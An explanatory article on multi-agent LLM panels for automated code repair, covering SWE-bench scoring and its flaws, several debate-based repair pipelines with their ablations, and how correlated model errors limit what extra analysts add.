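# Multi-agent LLM review for automated code repair: how independent analyses are combined and where the method fails

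## What is automated code repair, and what is a panel of agents meant to add?

Automated code repair uses software to fix faults in other software without a programmer writing the fix. Early tools such as GenProg searched for a fix by trying edits until the program passed its tests. Most of the field now uses large language models, and a system gets a user's written complaint and the project's complete source code, usually with no test that triggers the fault, and has to return a working change. Some systems use a panel of model instances instead of a single model. The instances study the complaint separately, read one another's analyses and revise their own, and a last step turns the outcome into one fix. Whether using a panel is worth the extra computation depends on what happens at each stage and on how fixes are measured.

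### From a bug report to a scored patch

An issue is a written report of a bug or of missing behaviour in a software project. Open-source projects usually keep their issues on GitHub, a hosting site, alongside the repository, which holds the project's source files and their history. Someone who wants to fix an issue submits a set of edits, called a patch, in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. For example, the author of one issue in Django, a widely used Python web framework, asked for a change to the code that opens a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database. The author wanted Django to launch the session with a particular Python function and pass the password in an environment variable. The developers' patch did this in a few lines.

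Identifying the files, functions or lines that must change is called fault localisation, and it is often hard. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows the scale of the search across 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects. On average, an issue ran to 195 words and a project to 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the developers' own fix touched 33 lines in one or two files. A standard keyword search, with room for 27,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of code, missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. Claude 2, the best model in the study, resolved 1.96% of the issues with keyword search and only 4.8% even when the researchers gave it the right files.

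Claude 2 wrote its patches in a single pass, whereas a coding agent works in a loop, running a search, reading the output, editing a file, running the code and choosing its next step. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies and divides the work into five phases: preparing the repository, localisation, repair, validating the patch, and selecting among patches. Human designers fix the order of the phases in advance in some systems, while in others the model decides as it goes.

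To score a patch, researchers run hidden tests, which the repair system never sees. Jimenez and colleagues took theirs from the projects' own past. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. Then they checked that at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. Tests of that kind show whether the issue is gone. Others, a median of 51 per task, show whether the patch has broken something that used to work. An issue counts as resolved only if the patch applies cleanly and every test passes, so for N issues

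resolve rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

where r is 1 for a resolved issue and 0 for any other. A nearly correct patch earns nothing.

Some of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that only one solution could pass. In August 2024 OpenAI published a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard benchmark for coding agents. To select them, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

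### What a pass does not prove

A patch can pass the hidden tests and still be wrong. In the Django task, the function that launches the session accepts only text in its environment variables, so the developers' patch converts the password to text first. The tests tried only passwords that were already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that passed without the conversion. They had GPT-5 write stricter tests for the Verified tasks and re-ran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Checking by hand, Yu and colleagues found and corrected 53 tasks where the new tests were tied too closely to the developers' solution. With those tasks left out, 1,683 patches still fail, about 15%.

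A patch can also pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them where each came from. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, which came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged, and the estimate of one half is already adjusted for this. Some of the rejections concerned style, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

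Other tests reject correct patches. Engineers working with OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. In one task from pylint, a code checker, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Contamination can also distort scores, since a model may have seen the benchmark's answers during training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix for one task from a fragment of its description, and OpenAI found similar leakage in every frontier model it tested.

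By late 2026, the top scores on the benchmark were close to 100%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a leaderboard that tests every model in the same minimal set-up, with a command line as its only tool. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 stood at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. GPT-5 had reached 69.0% in the same set-up. All of these are single agents, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. The top scores are surprising given OpenAI's audit. If about 82 of the 500 tasks have flaws that make them extremely difficult or impossible, a model that fails only 15 tasks must be passing at least 67 of the flawed ones. Leaked answers would explain that, but so would a good sense of how these projects name things, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

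In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since withdrawn the advice, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Again, some tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes.

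These flaws matter especially for panels. A final judge that chooses a sounder patch over a sloppy one earns no credit if both pass the tests, and loses a point if the sounder one fails an over-strict test. A panel's improvement over a 2024 model is also weak evidence that a panel would help a 2026 model that resolves nearly every task alone.

### How much a panel could gain

When several agents work on one issue they produce several patches, and together these form the candidate pool. Suppose three agents each attempt the same ten issues, with these results:

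| Issue | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | correct | wrong |
| 6 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each agent resolves six issues out of ten, a resolve rate of 60%. For eight of the issues, the pool contains at least one correct patch, so a perfect selector would score 80%, which is called the oracle rate. Selection matters only on issues 5 to 8, because every patch is right on issues 1 to 4 and none is right on 9 and 10. A selector that always chose wrongly on those four issues would score 40%, and one that picked at random would average 60%, the same as each agent alone.

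The gap between 60% and 80% exists only because the agents fail on different issues. If all three had resolved issues 1 to 6 and nothing else, the oracle rate would also be 60%. Early models did resolve different issues. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model they had trained for the task, resolved 91. Claude 2 had resolved only 42% of those 91. Counting an issue if either model succeeded gives about 163, nearly 50% more than Claude 2 alone. But both models failed on more than nine issues in ten, which left plenty of room for them to succeed on different ones. A panel can add at most three points to a single agent that already scores 97% on Verified.

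### The four stages

A full panel tries to improve the pool of candidates, whereas a selector can only choose from it. The panel works in four stages. In the separate analysis stage, each agent, or analyst, studies the issue without seeing the others' work and writes down where the fault lies and how to fix it. In the revision round, every agent reads the others' analyses and rewrites its own. A model then writes a synthesis, one document or plan drawn from the analyses. Finally, the final judge, which is a model or a fixed rule, selects, merges or rejects candidates.

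In the Django issue, an analyst that had overlooked the text conversion might pick it up from another's notes during revision. An analyst that had noticed it might equally drop it because the other two never mentioned it. In the ten-issue example, revision and synthesis might resolve issue 9, which no selector could, because they can produce a patch that no agent wrote at first. They can also turn a correct patch for issue 1 into a wrong one.

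Real systems shorten or extend the pattern. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of each. In DEIBase, a language model scores and ranks finished patches from different agents, with no revision step. SWE-Debate runs three rounds of debate among specialised agents.

Many multi-agent systems divide the labour instead of using a panel. MAGIS, from 2024, has four agents with different roles that hold meetings modelled on a software team's, and CodeR turns a plan into a graph of tasks for its agents. In the simplest version, a planner breaks up the job, a coder writes the patch and a tester checks it. Each agent does a different part once, so the coder inherits the planner's mistakes. The analysts on a panel all do the same part, and the designers rely on this repetition to catch mistakes. Neither arrangement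 has a clear lead. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined 80 approaches, from single models to elaborate multi-agent systems, and found that no single architecture consistently performed best.

### Why repetition might help

A coding agent reads only a small part of a project with 438,000 lines, and an early mistake can keep it in the wrong files for the rest of its run. Agents that start separately may search different files, so that at least one finds the right ones. If wrong analyses scatter across the code while right ones converge on the true fault, three agents that name the same function deserve more trust than one. This holds only to the extent that the agents err independently, and copies of one model may well make the same mistakes because they share their training.

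Criticism could lead a group of agents to an answer that none of them held at the start, which neither separate search nor agreement can do. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) suggests that a model might need an outside critic because, once it is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect mostly produces the same answer. One puzzle asks how many turns a small circle makes when it rolls once around a circle of three times its radius. The model answered three, went back over its formula and kept the answer. In a debate, a second instance told to disagree pointed out the extra turn that comes from travelling around the larger circle, and the judge settled on four, which is correct. On 200 trick questions of this kind, debate between GPT-3.5 instances reached 37.0% accuracy, against 29.5% for a majority vote over separate answers. GPT-4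 reached 51.0% without debate.

That paper and another from the same month, May 2023, introduced multi-agent debate in its now familiar form. In the second, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, read each other's answers and answer again. With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 85.0% on grade-school maths problems, against 81.0% for a majority vote and 77.0% for a single agent. The debate and majority-vote scores were within each other's margins of error, but debate had a wider lead over the vote on plain arithmetic, at 81.8% to 69.0%. Du and colleagues also found the agents "agreeable", perhaps because of how their developers had trained them, and got better answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. In October 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct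 Reasoning Yet* repeated the grade-school test, gave the majority vote as many responses as the debate had used, and found that the vote did significantly better.

It is still unclear whether debate helps. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found no statistically significant gain from unguided debate among copies of one model over having a model recheck its own answer in isolation. The 2023 experiments, though, used arithmetic, chess moves, translations and exam questions. A program can count votes on maths answers because two answers either match or differ, but two good patches for the same issue seldom match line for line. One advantage of code is that an agent that doubts another's claim about a repository can run the program to check it.

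## How does such a pipeline work, step by step?

Two systems from 2025 use very different panel designs. SLEAN makes five model calls for each bug, and none of its models runs a program. SWE-Debate maps the dependencies in a whole project, has its agents argue over routes through the map, and passes the plan they settle on to a search procedure that writes the patch. Two systems from 2026 add feedback from running the code.

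### SLEAN: two auditors and an arbiter

Vargas (2025) designed *SLEAN* as a panel that people without deep technical knowledge could run on their own computers. It consists of a small Python program and three prompts in text files. It uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic because models from different companies may make different mistakes. The models communicate only through the program.

In the first phase, each analyst receives a description of the bug and the source code. It returns an audit that gives the root cause, a ranked list of fixes with the exact code, and advice on implementing and testing them. Vargas writes this step as

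Aᵢ = Pᵢ(task, chunksᵢ)

where Pᵢ is model i, Aᵢ is its audit, and chunksᵢ is the source code, split into pieces if the model cannot take it all in at once.

The second phase is the revision round. Each analyst receives the bug description, the complete code, its own audit and the other analyst's audit:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ(task, corpus, Aᵢ, Aⱼ), with j ≠ i

Each analyst is prompted to compare the two audits for accuracy, depth, quality of fixes and strength of evidence. It returns a consolidated analysis, Cᵢ, and estimates what percentage of it came from each model. The two analysts do not have to agree, so the last phase can start from two conflicting analyses.

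In the third phase, a model called the arbiter acts as the final judge. It receives the bug description, the code and all four reports:

F = Pₐ(task, corpus, A₁, C₁, A₂, C₂)

The result, F, is a list of accepted and rejected fixes with a reason for each. The arbiter's prompt sets five quality gates: a fix must be technically sound, validated by peer review, free of conflicts with other fixes, minimal in its impact and backed by evidence. The arbiter decides whether a fix meets these gates by reading the fix, and the program does not check the decision.

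One test bug came with a complaint that began "Our cache system is completely broken!" The analysts proposed nine fixes, and the arbiter accepted five. The rejected fixes included print statements that OpenAI's model proposed adding to production code, and a repair to a queue-clearing function that already worked.

### How far to trust SLEAN's results

Vargas auto-generated 15 small programs with planted bugs and wrote a casual complaint for each, sometimes with an error log attached. The programs averaged five files and about 16,000 characters, so a whole program fit in each analyst's prompt. Locating a fault is much easier in programs this small than in a project of 438,000 lines.

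The analysts proposed 69 fixes, and the arbiter accepted 22 (31.9%) and rejected 47. Vargas applied the fixes by hand, ran the programs to confirm that the bugs were gone, and concluded that all 47 rejected fixes would have done harm, a term Vargas uses broadly. One rejected fix contained a syntax error that would have stopped the program from running, and another removed a program's ability to adapt to its environment. But the arbiter also rejected a switch to decimal arithmetic because nothing suggested that rounding errors were occurring, and that change would mostly have been unnecessary work.

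The acceptance rate is a poor measure of the panel's quality. For 11 of the 15 bugs, the arbiter accepted exactly one fix, so the rate for those bugs is one divided by the number of proposals, however well the arbiter judged them. Vargas also found that vague complaints led to a higher acceptance rate than detailed ones (35.1% against 28.1%). With only 37 and 32 proposals in the two groups, chance could easily produce that gap.

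A more serious gap is the lack of a single-agent baseline. The analysts were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 4. According to SLEAN's own reports, Claude contributed more on 14 of the 15 bugs. Claude alone might have produced the same working fixes if told to propose only the smallest fix that removes the cause, but Vargas did not test this. A fair test would also let Claude make as many calls as the panel.

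Vargas also asked whether agreement between the analysts predicts a good fix. Averaged across bugs, the acceptance rate was 34.1% for the four bugs with at least 80% agreement and 31.7% for the other 11. Pooling the fixes reverses the order, with 4 of 13 accepted (30.8%) for the high-agreement bugs and 18 of 56 (32.1%) for the rest. Four bugs are too few to support a conclusion either way.

The agreement percentages are doubtful because they are a model's impressions, which nobody calculated from the audits. Vargas copied them from the headers of the final reports, which a model had written. They also add up differently from bug to bug. For a bug in a banking program, the shares are 15% for GPT-3.5, 25% for Claude, 50% for the arbiter and 10% for agreement, a total of 100%. For a concurrency bug, the first three shares already total 100%, and the report adds 90% agreement.

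It is also unclear which model was the arbiter. The configuration lists GPT-3.5 with the same settings as the weaker analyst, an overlap Vargas names as a limitation, but Vargas elsewhere identifies the final reviewer as Claude. If GPT-3.5 arbitrated, a weaker model was overruling a stronger one, and if Claude did, it was judging its own proposals. The input sizes suggest it was Claude. By Vargas's conversion rate, the largest program takes up about 10,000 of GPT-3.5's configured 16,000 tokens. With 3,000 set aside for the answer, fewer than 3,000 would remain for the prompt and all four reports. Yet Vargas says every program went through all three phases without exceeding a limit.

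### SWE-Debate: from a map of the code to a plan

A single agent that makes an early mistake can get stuck in the wrong files, so *SWE-Debate* (Li, Shi and colleagues, July 2025) has several agents compare routes through the code before any agent writes a fix.

The pipeline begins with a dependency graph, which a program builds by reading the project's source code without running it. Each node is a piece of code, such as a class, function or variable. Each edge is a relationship between two pieces, such as one function calling another or one class inheriting from another. A language model then reads the issue and returns five names that appear in it as starting points.

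Users often describe a symptom without naming the code that causes it, so the system widens the search. For each starting point, it retrieves related code and asks the model for four additional relevant pieces, preferably from different files. It then follows the graph from each piece. At each step, the model picks the most promising neighbouring node and decides whether to continue, up to a chain of five nodes. Five starting points with four branches each give up to 20 chains. Each chain is a guess about how the fault spreads through the code, for example from a parent class to the classes that inherit from it.

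The system keeps six chains, the longest one and the five that differ most in meaning. In the first round of debate, each agent receives the issue and the six chains and votes for one, giving its reasons and a confidence score. The prompts for later rounds include only the chain with the most votes, so the debate cannot return to a better chain that lost the vote.

In the second round, five agents each receive the issue and the winning chain and write a plan that lists the places to change, the kind of change and its priority, with step-by-step instructions. Each agent then receives all five plans and returns a refined version of its own, including what it learned from the others and what might go wrong. Li and colleagues call this debate competitive and describe agents defending their proposals. In the prompt, however, they call it a "collaborative code review process" and tell the agents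 to refine their recommendations "based on collective wisdom", which encourages them to agree.

In the third round, synthesis, an agent acting as lead software architect receives the refined plans, resolves their conflicts and returns one ordered list of edits. Its prompt forbids steps such as "verify" or "check", because every instruction has to be a concrete change to the code. This makes the plan easy to carry out, but an analyst's doubts can reach the next stage only as side notes on risks or testing.

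The final stage writes the patch with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. Each node of the tree is a state of the code, and each branch is an action: searching, planning or editing. The first branches come from the steps of the plan. After every action, a model scores the result and explains the score, and the search uses the scores to choose where to go next. In its standard form, the rule picks the branch with the highest value of

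V + c √(ln N / n)

where V is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c controls how much the search favours neglected branches. SWE-Debate sets c to 1.41 and adds its own bonuses and penalties, some of which depend on how deep a node lies in the tree.

The agent is designed to run existing tests and write new ones after each edit, but Li and colleagues could not get the test environment working and ran their experiments without it. The search therefore relied on a model's evaluation of each edit, and no stage of the pipeline could use tests to confirm that the final patch fixed the bug.

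### A worked example from Django

Li and colleagues illustrate the debate with another Django issue, django-11999. Django lets developers limit a field to a list of choices, each with a short code stored in the database and a readable label shown to users. For a field named `foo`, Django adds a method, `get_foo_display()`, that returns the label. According to the issue, developers could no longer replace this method with their own as of version 2.2.

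A lone agent searches for the display method's implementation, finds `_get_FIELD_display` in `base.py`, and tries to repair it because the name matches the complaint. But that method works correctly. The fault is in `contribute_to_class`, a function in another file. Django runs it while building a class, and it overwrites the developer's method with the automatic one.

In the debate, one agent argues for changing `_get_FIELD_display` and another for changing `contribute_to_class`. They conclude that it is better to stop Django from overwriting the class's own method than to work around the problem later. Their plan, an edit of about three lines, adds the condition `if not hasattr(cls, method_name)` so that Django attaches the automatic method only when the class has no method of that name.

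Django's code history shows that the project's original fix did the same. Before that, a contributor had suggested this condition in Django's issue tracker, and a maintainer, Carlton Gibson, had objected. He explained that in version 2.1 the outcome depended on whether the developer had written the custom method before or after the field, and that the condition would only change which order failed.

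The condition later caused a different bug, because `hasattr` also finds inherited methods. If a child class changed the list of choices, Django found the parent's automatic method and did not create a new one, so the child kept using the parent's labels. A commenter on a later ticket in Django's tracker traced the problem to that line, and Django's developers replaced it with a check on the methods defined in the class itself.

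The debate found the right function and matched the developers' fix, including its flaw. That is weak evidence that the agents worked out the fix themselves, because Django's fix had been public for years before DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the model they used. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the benchmark's projects in training, but argue that their system outperforms others using the same model because it reasons better.

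### What the debate added to SWE-Debate

On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Debate resolved 207 of 500 issues, or 41.4%. The table compares it with other systems that used the same model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and with versions of SWE-Debate that had one part removed.

| Set-up | Issues resolved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Debate, complete | 207 | 41.4% |
| SWE-agent and OpenHands (single coding agents) | 194 each | 38.8% |
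| SWE-Debate without debate | 186 | 37.2% |
| SWE-Debate without the edit plan | 177 | 35.4% |
| SWE-Search (tree search alone) | 177 | 35.4% |
| SWE-Debate without multiple chains | 157 | 31.4% |

The complete system beat the best single agents by 13 of 500 issues, or 2.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues also describe this as a 6.7% improvement, which is the same gap relative to the single agents' 38.8%. They give one score for each system and no margin of error, and a lead this small could shrink or disappear if they ran the systems again.

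Removing any of the three parts puts SWE-Debate below the simpler agents. Without the edit plan, it scores the same as SWE-Search, which makes sense because SWE-Debate extends SWE-Search and uses the plan to pass the debate's conclusions to the search. Without multiple chains, it resolves 20 fewer issues than SWE-Search, so a plan based on a single guess about the fault seems to be worse than no plan. With only one chain, the agents have nothing to compare, and a bad plan can send the search to the wrong files.

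Removing debate reduces the number of resolved issues by 21, the smallest loss of the three ablations. Doing so also removes many model calls, so the ablation cannot show how much of the loss comes from agents no longer reading one another's plans and how much from less computation.

The improvement in fault localisation was much larger than the improvement in repair. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, SWE-Debate found all the files that needed changing in 81.67% of cases, against 67.00% for SWE-agent with the same model. In a smaller test on 75 issues, chains of five nodes worked best, with 86.7% accuracy, while longer chains brought in irrelevant code. The two benchmarks contain different issues, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but SWE-Debate led by almost 15 points in finding files and by under three points in fixing issues. An agent that has found the right file still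 has to work out the right change, and SWE-Debate had no tests to help with that.

All the agents ran on one model, with different prompts to give them different perspectives. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest mixing models in future. The choice of agent software may also matter more than the debate. CometAPI's *What is DeepSeek V3.1* reproduces DeepSeek's scores, which show the same model resolving 45.4% of issues with the company's internal agent framework, four points above SWE-Debate. By January 2026 the leading system on the benchmark, Trae Agent, had reached 78.80%, according to *Agent Based Ensemble Reasoning for Repository Level Issue Resolution* (2026).

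### Debate over what the program did

In SLEAN and SWE-Debate, the agents argue about code they have only read. *From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceRepair, which first runs the faulty program and records what happens. A probe agent adds logging statements that print the values of important variables, and the system runs the failing tests. All later agents receive the last 2,000 bytes of the log, because the useful evidence usually comes just before the failure.

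In one bug from a Java compression library, a method should skip ten bytes of input but skips none. An agent that only reads the code blames the line that subtracts the skipped bytes from the total. The log shows that the skip function returned 0 and the loop stopped at once, so the program never reached that line. The correct fix is to read the remaining bytes when skipping fails.

Three repair agents then write patches with different strategies. One adds protective checks, another traces how the wrong value arose, and the third compares the code with its documentation and intended behaviour. The system runs the tests on each patch and scores it 0 if the project does not build, 1 if it builds but fails a test, and 2 if it passes everything. The process ends if a patch scores 2. Otherwise, the agents criticise one another's failed patches, using the log and the test results, and each agent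 rewrites the faulty method from the original code. After up to three rounds, a judge reads summaries of the remaining attempts and writes a final version.

In TraceRepair, debate starts only after every patch has failed the tests, so it cannot turn a passing patch into a failing one. SLEAN and SWE-Debate lack this protection. But TraceRepair needs tests that reproduce the fault, and most issues lack them.

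Wu and colleagues tested TraceRepair on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, and told the system which line was faulty. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it correctly fixed 392 of 673 bugs. Two of the researchers compared each patch with the developers' own to decide whether it was correct, and 60 more patches passed the tests but failed this check. The count by stage shows where the fixes came from:

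| Stage | Correct fixes added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First patches, before debate | 326 | 326 |
| Debate round 1 | 33 | 359 |
| Debate round 2 | 21 | 380 |
| Debate round 3 | 8 | 388 |
| Judge | 4 | 392 |

Debate and the judge together contributed 66 fixes, about a sixth of the total. Some of these might have come from retrying alone, since every round gives the agents new attempts.

In an ablation on 255 bugs that need a change to only one method, the model alone fixed 102. Adding debate without logs raised this to 154, adding logs without debate raised it to 158, and the full system fixed 177. The benefits of debate and logs partly overlap, since debate added 52 fixes without the logs but only 19 with them. Removing any one of the three strategies reduced the number of fixes by 6 to 11.

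With the older GPT-3.5, TraceRepair fixed 224 bugs, while ReinFix, a system that looks up similar past repairs, fixed 241 with the same model. On 21 newer bugs that the model could not have seen in training, TraceRepair fixed 10, and a single model that retried with test feedback fixed 8. That difference is too small to conclude much about the debate.

### Proposing without debating

Multi²Fixer (Hu, Fang and colleagues, July 2026) drops the revision round. It is designed for bugs that require changes in several separate places, called hunks. These hunks often depend on one another. For instance, one edit may add a setting that another edit has to read, so a system that writes everything at once can get one part right and still fail.

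An analysis agent first explores the project with tools and writes a bug report. A coordinator then draws a graph of how the hunks depend on each other and picks one to repair first. Three proposer agents each write an edit for that hunk without seeing the others' work. The coordinator chooses one edit, adds it to the partial patch and picks the next hunk. It can also return to an earlier hunk if a later edit shows that the edit chosen there was wrong.

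Tests are little help in choosing between edits for one hunk, because the program may still fail until every hunk is right. The coordinator groups similar edits together and scores each edit c as

S(c) = κ(c) + s_ctx(c) + s_state(c) + s_rel(c)

where κ is the share of proposers that wrote a similar edit. The other three terms, each between 0 and 1, are the coordinator's estimates of how well the edit fits the bug report and the surrounding code, the edits already accepted, and the hunks still to come. If two of the three proposers write nearly the same edit, it gets a κ of 2/3 and the odd one out gets 1/3, a lead that the other terms can easily outweigh. Once the patch is complete, the system compiles it, runs the tests, and gives a model up to three attempts at each stage to correct any errors.

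With GPT-3.5, Multi²Fixer correctly fixed 326 of 835 Defects4J bugs. PReMM, the strongest earlier system that Hu and colleagues compared on the full set, fixed 307, but it tested at most 15 patches per bug, while Multi²Fixer could test up to 35. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Multi²Fixer correctly fixed 420. Hu and colleagues told the system which functions were faulty, which is less exact than the line that Wu and colleagues supplied.

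The ablations cover the 372 bugs with several hunks. GPT-3.5 fixed 52 of them when it wrote the whole patch at once, 79 when it repaired the hunks one at a time in a random order, and 81 when it followed the order of the developers' patch. It fixed 89 when the coordinator chose the order. Most of the gain comes from dividing the work, and a smaller part comes from the coordinator's planning. Feedback from the compiler and the tests mattered even more, since the full system fixed only 40 bugs without it.

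Going from three proposers to five lowered performance by 3 to 10% on a sample of 100 of these bugs. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra edits added more noise than useful variety. The coordinator also used up its 20 steps on 11 of the 16 bugs with ten or more hunks, because it kept revising hunks it had already repaired.

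## How independent are the first analyses?

Keeping the analysts apart in the first stage stops one analyst's mistake from spreading to the rest, but it does not make their errors statistically independent. Errors are independent only if one analyst being wrong about a bug does not change the chance that another is wrong about it. In practice, models tend to make correlated errors, meaning they are wrong on the same cases and often in the same way. The stronger this correlation, the less a second or third analysis adds.

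### Why separate agents make the same mistake

Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses. Their answers differ because the software picks each word partly at random, but if one copy lacks knowledge of a Django quirk, they all do. Models from different companies have different weights, but they were trained on much of the same public text and code.

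Analysts also read the same material. The Django complaint about `get_foo_display()` would lead any agent that searches for that name to the wrong file. A system that retrieves files once and hands them to every analyst has the same problem. Whenever the keyword search in the original SWE-bench experiments found none of the right files, three analysts relying on it would all have failed, even if different companies had built them.

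Models also tend to make the same kind of error. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), researchers inspected model-written repairs by hand and judged that 72.7% contained a "repair hallucination", such as a wrong condition or a fix that covers only some of the cases. The most common kind, across all the models and tasks, was misidentifying where the bug's cause lay. Two models can both get the location wrong and still blame different lines, so this is only indirect evidence that analysts would agree on a wrong answer.

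### What shared mistakes cost a vote

Suppose three analysts each diagnose 70% of bugs correctly, and the panel adopts the majority view. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

Now suppose that on half the bugs, the analysts are always all right or all wrong together. On those bugs, the panel does no better than one analyst, at 70%. On the other half, it scores 78.4%. The average is 74.2%, so the panel keeps only half of its gain over one analyst but costs just as much to run.

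Both figures assume that two wrong analysts always outvote a right one, but two wrong analysts may blame different functions. If independent analysts never gave the same wrong explanation, and the panel picked at random whenever all three disagreed, it would also be right on a third of the 18.9% of bugs where only one analyst is right, raising its score to 84.7%. A panel is therefore less accurate when its analysts fail on the same bugs, and even less accurate when they also give the same wrong answer.

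A formula from survey statistics, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed, converts correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the voters always fail together. The average of n independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. In the example with the shared draw, r is 0.5, so the three analysts are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent votes.

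| Correlation r | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 |
| 0.44 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 |

Adding voters cannot raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/r, which is about 2.3 at a correlation of 0.44. The formula assumes that all voters are equally good and all pairs are equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide for a panel of strong and weak models.

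### How often models err together

The largest of these comparisons, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, against 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten options, it was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

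Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they picked at random, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to a panel, since a tempting wrong answer collects votes either way. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a panel of them is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

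*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct for each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By Kish's formula, this makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

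The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated models with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority vote was right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent. On two other language datasets, the majority vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best single model. In a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.44, which made the nine votes equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

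Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed, but ambiguity does not explain most of the effect. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in code review, where a model writes an open-ended answer instead of choosing a label.

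Agreement is most dangerous when two models accept the same false claim, because nothing then prompts anyone to check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break down the probability of this event, which they call false agreement:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

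One study tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true-or-false claims from five datasets. On three of the datasets, which covered reading comprehension and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the share was below 3%.

They also propose a partial check that needs no answer key. Both models judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On those three datasets, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the models' false agreements. It misses any case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

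### When every analyst is wrong

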